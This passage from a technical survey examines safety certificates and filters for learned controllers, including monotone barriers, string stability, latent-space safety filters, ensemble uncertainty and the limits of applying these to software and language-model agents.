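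Under these assumptions, checking two corners of a box of states covers every state in the box, without a Lipschitz constant. Let B be a barrier that never decreases when a state variable rises, and suppose the designer wants to show that B stays at or below a level δ. For each box, the program checks that if B is at most δ at the lowest corner, then B is also at most δ at the state that follows the highest corner. Take any state x in the box with B(x) ≤ δ. B is no larger at the lowest corner than at x, so the check guarantees that B is at most δ at the state after the highest corner. The state after x is no higher than that state, so B is at most δ there too.

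Alavi and colleagues needed nine simulator queries for a population model with two species, while a method based on Lipschitz constants needed a million. With 100 species, they needed 107 queries, and the Lipschitz method would have needed at least on the order of 2¹⁰⁰. Their largest system was a power-grid model with 13,659 state variables, which took 13,666 queries and 13 minutes.

The number of queries grows in proportion to the dimension only if the number of boxes does not also grow with the dimension. This is a real restriction, because even in a traffic example with two variables, four boxes were not enough and the program ended up with 103,000. Checking several steps ahead can reduce the number of boxes, and the certificate for 1,000 stretches of road used 50,000 steps.

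Many agents do not satisfy the assumptions. A hanging pendulum isn't monotone, because the further it swings to the right, the harder gravity pulls it to the left. An obstacle in the middle of a room can't be the unsafe set either, because every state beyond it would also have to count as unsafe. Alavi and colleagues point out that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, but the resulting bounds can be loose. Their method also queries a simulator at chosen states, which an agent in an unfamiliar environment doesn't have.

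### Systems made of similar parts

Decomposition is another way to keep the proofs small. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, consider groups of agents such as a line of vehicles. They want string stability, which means that a disturbance does not grow as it passes from one agent to the next. Each agent i has its own Lyapunov function Vᵢ, and its next value must satisfy

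Vᵢ(next) ≤ Σ γᵢⱼVⱼ + ψ|dᵢ|,

where the sum runs over the agent and its neighbours, dᵢ is a disturbance and ψ ≥ 0 is a constant. The weights γᵢⱼ for each agent must add up to at most 1 − ε, which is called a small-gain condition.

Suppose each vehicle has a weight of 0.6 on its own V and 0.3 on the V of the vehicle ahead, so ε = 0.1. If every V starts at 1 or less and there is no disturbance, every V is at most 0.9 after one step and 0.81 after two, however long the line is. With disturbances of size up to d, every V eventually falls to about ψd/ε or less.

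Each agent's condition involves only that agent and its neighbours, and agents with the same dynamics and the same kind of position in the network can share a certificate. Training and verification took about 1,100 seconds for both 10 and 50 vehicles, because the program verified the same few representative agents in both cases. Without this reuse, the 50-vehicle case did not finish within four hours. Zhou and colleagues also certified 20 drones and 50 power inverters. These systems each have between 100 and 150 state variables, but no agent has more than six.

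The small-gain condition requires the agents to influence each other only weakly. A group of similar vehicles can meet it, but a robot hand holding a tool probably can't, because each finger's motion depends strongly on the others.

Zhou and colleagues also allow learned dynamics. They measure the model's largest error ê on a grid and require V to satisfy its condition with an extra margin of

L_V · ( ê + ½(L_f + L_m)|Δ| ),

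where L_V, L_f and L_m are Lipschitz constants of V, the true dynamics and the model, and |Δ| is the diagonal of a grid cell. They assume that physics supplies L_f. For a drone that follows another drone, the grid has to cover the positions and velocities of both, which makes at least twelve variables. With 100 points per axis, that is 10²⁴ points again. Decomposition has made the proof affordable here, but not the measurement of the model's error.

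### Following an error through the model

Suppose a model's prediction for one step is off by at most e, and the true dynamics can stretch the distance between two states by a factor of at most L. If the real and the predicted states are a distance d apart, then after one more step they are at most Ld + e apart. Starting from the same state, the gap after T steps is at most

e(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵀ⁻¹) = e(Lᵀ − 1)/(L − 1).

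The table uses e = 0.001. (For L = 1, the sum is simply eT.)

| L | Gap after 10 steps | After 44 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.044 | 0.10 |
| 1.1 | 0.016 | 0.65 | 138 |

Suppose a learned model starts from the true state and adds an error of at most e = 0.001 at each step, while the dynamics multiply the distance between any two states by at most L. If L = 0.9, the gap between the predicted and true states never exceeds e/(1 − L) = 0.01. If L = 1.1, the gap can reach about 0.65 after 44 steps, which makes the prediction nearly useless in a safe set of radius 1. These are worst cases, and real errors often partly cancel.

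A Lyapunov or barrier condition is checked only one step ahead, and the agent observes the real state before the next step, so each check has to allow for only one step's prediction error. The error grows when a program simulates a backup policy from the current state, plans many steps ahead in a predictive filter, or computes values from the model.

The auxiliary Q-functions are an extreme case, because at γ = 0.996 they depend on hundreds of future steps. Suppose a deterministic model has e = 0.001 and L = 1, and an auxiliary reward between 0 and 1 changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. The reward predicted t steps ahead can then be off by 0.001t, up to a maximum of 1. With discounting, these errors can add up to about 60 in a value that can be at most 250. Computing the Q-functions from the certificate's model would need fewer samples, but a model accurate enough for a one-step certificate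 may be much too inaccurate for the penalty.

### Networks that agree and are wrong

The bound on e has to hold throughout the certified set, including states the agent has not visited. A neural network does not provide error bands as a Gaussian process does, so researchers often train several networks from different random starting weights (an ensemble) and use their disagreement to estimate the error.

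Disagreement between the models in an ensemble is not a calibrated measure of their error outside the range of the training data. Suppose an agent has measured the cubic system dx/dt = −x + x³ only between −0.5 and 0.5, and fits a straight line. The best fit is −0.85x, which is within 0.05 of the true rate throughout that range. At x = 1.2 the line predicts a rate of −1.02, towards the rest state at 0, but the true rate is +0.53, away from it. Ten lines, each fitted to a different sample from the same range, would be nearly identical, so they would agree closely at x = 1.2 and all have the wrong sign. Neural networks are more flexible than lines, but networks with the same design, training method and data can share a bias in the same way.

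A certificate computed from this linear model is worse than none, because it covers states from which the real system diverges. Under the model, V = x² decreases everywhere, so the program certifies every state. Using the largest error in the data, 0.05, as a margin excludes only states within 0.06 of rest. A conformal margin calibrated on runs inside the measured range would not help either, because those runs contain no large errors.

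Searching for the largest certified set makes this kind of mistake more likely. The search extends the set wherever the model predicts a return, so it tends to include states where that prediction is wrong. Training a network can have the same effect when it adjusts both the policy and the certificate to fit the model.

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example with a simulated car. The training data never showed the car entering one of the two forbidden regions, and the model wrongly predicted that a car entering that region would jump to a safe place outside it. A policy trained on such predictions can learn that driving into the region is safe.

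### When the margin uses up the safe set

A designer who distrusts the model can choose a larger error margin, but when the model has many variables, that margin may leave no states that can be certified as safe. If the prediction for each of n variables can be off by e, the whole prediction can be off by a distance of e√n.

Consider a version of the cubic system in n dimensions, in which a state at distance r from rest moves towards it at speed r − r³. With V equal to the squared distance, the certificate holds where

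r − r³ > e√n.

With e = 0.1 and one variable, the condition holds from 0.11 to 0.94, the range found earlier. With twelve variables, it holds only between 0.42 and 0.72, so the certificate guarantees a return only to within 0.42 of rest. The left side is never larger than 0.385, so with fifteen variables the certified set is empty, even though the system is no less stable and the model is just as accurate for each variable. To keep the same certified set, the error per variable would have to shrink in proportion to 1/√n, while the amount of data needed to cover the region grows much faster.

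### Learned reachability

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes the largest safe set directly. Let l(x) be positive at acceptable states and negative at failures. The safety value V(x) is the lowest l that the agent will encounter from x onwards if it acts as safely as possible. It satisfies

V(x) = min( l(x), max V(x′) ),

where the maximum runs over the available actions and x′ is the next state. If V(x) is negative, the agent will fail whatever it does. On a grid, a program can solve this equation accurately for a few variables, but the number of cells soon makes that impossible.

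DeepReach, a method by Somil Bansal and Claire Tomlin, replaces the grid with a neural network trained to satisfy the continuous-time version of the equation at randomly chosen states and times. Memory use then depends on the network's size instead of the number of cells. But a small average error in the equation does not prove that V has the right sign at every state, so the result needs a separate check.

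The conformal check described earlier, which accepts only states where V exceeds a threshold, can provide a probabilistic guarantee. If the threshold is chosen beforehand, about 13,800 runs of the learned safety policy without a failure show, with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁶, that at most 0.1% of the accepted states are unsafe. The number of runs required is the same in two dimensions and in twelve.

However, 0.1% can be a large region in high dimensions. In a twelve-dimensional cube, a smaller cube that spans 56% of every axis fills only 0.1% of the volume, and an agent could easily spend much of its time there. If the test runs take place in a learned model, the check measures errors in V but not in the model.

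### States that an encoder merges

A robot that sees through a camera observes images instead of state variables. To handle this, a world model uses an encoder to compress each observation into a vector called a latent state, and a dynamics network to predict the next latent state. A latent safety filter computes a safety value for these latent states and switches to a fallback policy when the predicted next state's value is too low.

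*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) applies reachability analysis to a 544-dimensional latent state. An exact solution is infeasible at that size, so later filters of this type train the safety value with reinforcement learning on the world model's predictions. Even with an exact solution, the filter would have to treat two physical states alike if the encoder gave them the same latent state.

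Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, construct a system in which this defeats every certificate. A simple case has two variables,

dx₁/dt = u,
dx₂/dt = 0.1x₂,

and an encoder that keeps only x₁. The system is safe while h = 1 − x₁ − x₂ is at least zero. Suppose the agent does nothing and x₁ = 0. If x₂ starts at 0, h stays at 1 forever. If x₂ starts at 0.01, it grows until h turns negative after about 46 time units. The latent state is 0 in both cases throughout, and the latent model predicts it perfectly. No monitor that uses only the latent states and actions can tell the two cases apart. Something similar could happen if x₂ were the temperature of a motor that the camera doesn't show.

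If the hidden variable settles down instead of growing, the certificate can still be useful. For a latent barrier that never overstates the safety of one chosen reference state per latent state, Mootz and colleagues prove that

h ≥ −( Lγ/α + D ).

Here γ is the error of the latent model, L bounds the slope of the barrier, and α is the rate in the barrier condition. D is the maximum amount by which safety can fall below the reference value among reachable states with the same latent state. If the hidden variable follows dx₂/dt = 0.1x₁ − x₂ with |x₁| ≤ 1 and starts within 0.1 of zero, it stays within 0.1 of zero, so D is at most 0.2. In the growing case, D has no upper limit.

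Prediction errors give an estimate of γ but not of D. In tests with learned encoders for a cart-pole, D indicated which encoders gave a useful bound, but the model error didn't. Estimating D requires knowing the true state, at least during testing.

### A block that the filter could not see

In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) tested what information an encoder leaves out. In their simulation, a planner pushes a ball through a U-shaped maze with a block at a random position. The block appears in the camera images but not in the readings of the ball's position and speed. At each step, the filter either accepts the planned push or brakes.

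One study compared filters based on three representations: the planner's own latent state, a latent state trained for both prediction and safety, and one from a separate encoder trained only on safety labels. It used conformal prediction to set each filter's threshold so that the filter would accept about 2% of hazardous actions.

| Representation | Hazards accepted | Block hazards accepted | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
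|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's latent state | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% | 39% |
| Trained for both | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% | 72% |

All three filters met their calibrated miss rate of 2%, but that rate is an average over all hazards, and the walls caused most of them. The filter on the planner's latent state missed more than 14% of the hazards caused by the block.

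Mootz and colleagues also built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. The filter on the planner's latent state got both scenes right in none of the pairs, while the filter with the separate encoder got both right in 86%.

The separate encoder also let the planner reach as many goals as it did without any filter, while contacts with the block fell from 11% of episodes to 1%. This repair seems promising, but it needs labelled examples of the hazard, which a designer won't have for a side effect they haven't thought of. The calibration also used random actions, so the 2% guarantee does not strictly cover the actions the planner proposes.

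### Detecting unfamiliar states

Seo and colleagues try to keep the agent away from situations outside the world model's training data. They train an ensemble of networks to predict the next latent state and measure how much more spread out the pooled predictions are than the individual ones. This measures disagreement between the networks while excluding noise that they all predict. If the disagreement exceeds a threshold, the transition counts as a failure in the safety value computation, so the fallback policy learns to avoid such situations in advance.

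In the test, a simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. Each row covers 1,000 random starting positions.

| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Latent filter without the ensemble | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Latent filter with ensemble disagreement | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| Latent filter with disagreement and noise combined | 54% | 18% | 28% |

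Halving the failure rate is useful, but a method that still fails in one of five attempts is far from certified. Its conformal guarantee limits only how often the program flags a familiar transition as unfamiliar. Safety depends on how often the program misses an unfamiliar one, which the guarantee does not limit. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that they do not guarantee the safety of the whole filter.

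An ensemble can also miss a change in the world. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, trained a world model on 1,500 trajectories of a simulated car, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The ensemble's disagreement stayed low across the state space because every network had learned the old speed, and the filter of Seo and colleagues let the car hit an obstacle.

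After each step, Cao and Bansal measure the prediction error by comparing the predicted latent state with the one the encoder infers from the new image. They use recent errors to set a radius, and the filter acts on the lowest safety value it can find within that radius of the next prediction. In a slippery zone, the errors rose, the radius grew, and the filter steered the car away in time.

Their guarantee limits how often the prediction error exceeds the radius. With probability at least 1 − α_cal over new trajectories of the same kind as the calibration data, the share of such steps is at most

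α + α_traj + (max(α, 1 − α) + λ)/(Tλ),

where α and α_traj are chosen error levels, λ is a step size and T the number of steps. With α = 0.1, α_traj = 0.05, λ = 0.05 and T = 1,000, the limit is about 17% of steps. It isn't a limit on collisions, because the safety value is itself a learned estimate.

The method can react only after it observes an error, so it helps when the model becomes inaccurate some way before the hazard, but not when the first surprising step is also the harmful one. It also can't detect what the encoder leaves out. In the two-variable example, the predicted and inferred latent states are identical at every step, so the radius would shrink while the hidden variable grew.

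### Software and language-model agents

Certificates from control theory are even harder to apply to an agent that runs commands on a computer. The state would have to include every file, running process and password the agent can affect, and the messages it has sent to people. The dynamics would have to specify how any command changes all of these, and how people and remote servers respond.

The worst problem is probably how to measure distance. Lipschitz bounds, grids and Gaussian processes all assume that nearby states and actions have similar results, but one extra space in a delete command can change its target from a single folder to the whole disk. A designer could measure distance by a command's effects, such as the number of files it changes, but that requires already knowing the dynamics.

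A guaranteed return is possible for part of such a system. If the agent works on an isolated machine, restoring a saved copy of the disk brings back every file exactly, but an email can't be undone once someone has read it. A shield of the kind used for finite models fits software better than a Lyapunov function, because it requires knowing only which transitions are possible. For example, an operating system that lets the agent write to only one folder keeps it from changing files elsewhere, as long as the operating system has no flaw that the agent can exploit.

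Text generation by itself looks more tractable. The state can be the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or part of a word). The dynamics are known exactly, since each step appends the chosen token. Given a score h that is positive for acceptable text, a filter could allow only tokens that satisfy the discrete barrier condition. Ending the text can serve as the backup action. All the difficulty is in h, which has to score any possible text by its meaning. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ texts of 100 tokens, and no training set covers more than a tiny fraction of them.

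*BarrierSteer* (2026) learns a barrier on a language model's hidden states, the vectors computed during text generation, and steers them towards a learned safe set. The paper states that this gives no worst-case guarantee. The safety data are finite, so the barrier can misclassify hidden states it has not seen. Even when it classifies a hidden state as safe, the later layers and the choice of tokens can still produce unsafe text. *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (2026) also applies control theory to text, using a barrier Lyapunov function, which grows without limit at the edge of the permitted set. Such a margin applies to the quantity the function measures, so its usefulness depends on how well that quantity tracks the text's meaning.

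If an agent acts through its text, the barrier would need a model of the machine even with a perfect score for the text, because the same command can be harmless on one machine and destructive on another. Stopping also isn't always a safe backup action. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it in a worse state than if it had finished or never begun.
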